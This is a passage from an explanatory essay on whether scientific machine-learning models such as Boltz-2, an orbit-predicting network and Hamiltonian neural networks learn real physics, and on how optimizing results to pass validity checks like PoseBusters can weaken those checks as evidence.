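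Two other studies found that Boltz-2 does respond to mutations. In *BoltzOmics*, its predictions of drug binding to mutant proteins had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.60 with experiments, compared with about 0.4 or less for docking programs. For unmutated proteins, its correlation was about 0.75. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* reports a correlation of about 0.81 on a small group of enzymes, some with mutations that cause drug resistance. A simple guess based on each drug's average strength had a correlation of 0.53. Boltz-2 underestimated strong binders and overestimated weak ones, but it largely ranked them correctly.

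These results don't contradict those of Masters and colleagues. Natural mutations usually change one or a few amino acids, and the training data may include similar cases. Replacing a whole pocket takes the model far outside that range.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, sampled rare structures from Boltz-2 and found signs of both physics and memorization. In one test, a drug could bind to either of two pockets on a protein. When the drug was alone, it was in the main pocket in 99.97% of the model's structures. When a second drug occupied that pocket, the first was in the other pocket in 99.99% of structures, which agrees with experiment. But the training data included structures very similar to both arrangements. Boltz-2 also gave chignolin, a protein of ten amino acids, a 0.0025% chance of being outside its folded state, whereas experiments put the unfolded share at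 about 45%.

### Accurate orbits from the wrong force

A model can pass the test it was trained for and fail a closely related one. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a neural network on simulated planetary orbits. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, the data covered 10 million solar systems, and the network predicted the planets' paths almost perfectly. The researchers then had it predict the force on each planet and fitted a formula to its predictions. The formula differed from Newton's law of gravitation and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

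Suppose the sun pulled planets like a spring, with a force proportional to distance, and we chose the spring's stiffness to match Earth's orbit. Earth would still circle the sun in one year, and we couldn't tell from its orbit alone that the force law was wrong, because a circular orbit depends on the force at only one distance. But Mars, which is about 1.5 times as far from the sun, would also take one year instead of 1.9.

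Vafa's network was trained on orbits at many distances, so it had more information. But orbits can be predicted without forces, as Kepler did with ellipses decades before Newton. The wrong force law is therefore good evidence that what the network learned was not organized around Newton's law, but not that its predicted orbits are unreliable for solar systems like those in its training data.

The result may not generalize to larger models, either. The network had 109 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the largest language models of the time had about 10,000 times as many. The researchers also gave orbital data to three much larger models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and got strange force laws from them too. But these models had only the data in their prompts and no special training on orbits, and all three are now more than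 a year old.

### Does conservation explain the advantage?

Passing a conservation check can also lead people to credit the wrong part of a model. In 2019, Sam Greydanus and colleagues introduced Hamiltonian neural networks, which learn a formula for a system's energy and derive the motion from it. The predicted motion conserves the learned energy, apart from errors caused by finite time steps. These networks predicted the behavior of simple mechanical systems much better than ordinary networks did, and many researchers attributed the improvement to energy conservation.

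In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022), Nate Gruver and colleagues tested whether these networks owe their advantage to built-in energy conservation by removing parts of the design separately. They found that most of the advantage came from predicting acceleration directly and using convenient coordinates. A network with those features but no built-in conservation did as well or better on systems that conserve energy, and much better on systems with friction or contact, where the constraint is wrong.

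Conservation matters more in later work on interatomic potentials. Direct-force models also predict accelerations, in effect, but Fu and colleagues found that energy drifts in simulations that use them. This is compatible with Gruver's findings, because Gruver's systems had only a few moving parts, and an accurate network could nearly conserve their energy without a constraint that enforced this. In long simulations of atoms, small violations have more time to build up.

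### When optimizing for the check is worth it

A developer can fairly reply that forcing a model to obey an exact law must make it more physical, because a correct result must obey that law. For some laws, this is provably true. Suppose a tank receives exactly 100 liters of water a minute and its level stays constant, so its three outflows must add up to 100. The true flows are 45, 33 and 22, but a model predicts 50, 30 and 26, which add up to 106. The smallest correction subtracts 2 from each, giving 48, 28 and 24.

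The correction reduces the sum of the squared errors from 50 to 38, and if the total is 100, it cannot increase that sum, whatever the true flows are. But the second flow is now further from its true value, and checking the total now shows only whether the software subtracted correctly.

The same correction does harm if the total is wrong. If the true flows had been 50, 30 and 26, it would have spoiled a perfect prediction. PoseBusters has a similar problem with drugs that bind to metal ions, because the atoms can be closer together than the test allows. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) shows accurate poses that the test rejects for this reason. Steering such a pose until it passed would make it less accurate.

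The guarantee also doesn't cover rules such as "atoms must not overlap". There may be several ways to separate two clashing molecules, and the shortest can lead away from the true pose.

Measuring properties that a check does not cover can show whether forcing results to pass it also improved them. When Cai and colleagues corrected the shapes of isolated drug molecules, errors in four calculated properties, including energy and electric polarity, fell by 10% to 36%. The method did not target those properties, so the smaller errors are better evidence of improvement than the higher validity score.

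Optimizing for the check can also improve the model while making a pass weaker evidence that a result is correct. If, in the example of 1,000 results, it corrects 100 of the 400 wrong ones but lowers the detection rate to 0.05, the check passes 686 correct results instead of 588. But about 29% of the passes are now wrong, compared with 25% before, so the user has more reason to check each result in some other way.

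### Checks that the developer hasn't used

The most direct remedy is to leave some checks unused while developing the method. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues used three checks that their method doesn't enforce. They compared bond lengths and angles throughout the structure with ideal values, calculated the energy after a short relaxation, and counted contacts between atoms. None showed appreciable damage, so the method probably hadn't just moved the faults elsewhere.

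A held-back check should also test something that passing the optimized check doesn't guarantee. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* describes predictions of a drug bound to the enzyme LRRK2. All of them placed the drug within 1.3 ångströms of its measured position, but most got the shape of part of the surrounding pocket wrong. The most accurate placement, at 0.55 ångström, had a distorted ring in the drug. If developers revise the model until failures on the held-back checks disappear, those checks become part of the target too.

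The test conditions should also differ from those used in development. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the accuracy of four co-folding models depended on how closely a test case resembled their training data. When Cai and colleagues tested 177 complexes released after Boltz-2's training data ended, every version also placed fewer drugs accurately, but AtomSteer's advantage in double-bond angles barely changed. AtomSteer corrects these angles using a chemical rule that applies equally to new molecules, while accurate placement depends more on what the model has learned from examples.

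Tests should include cases where the drug does not bind. A model that always puts the drug in the pocket can score well on a benchmark made up entirely of drugs that bind. Testing the model on an altered pocket reveals this, as long as a simulation or experiment confirms that the drug no longer binds there.

Finally, a reviewer can ask where each adjusted number came from. Adjusting a number is not a fault in itself. PoseBusters' limits are adjusted too, but Buttenschoen and colleagues explain that they set them so that measured structures would pass. The low false alarm rate on those structures is therefore unsurprising, and a user who wants an independent estimate has to test the limits on measured structures that were not used to set them.
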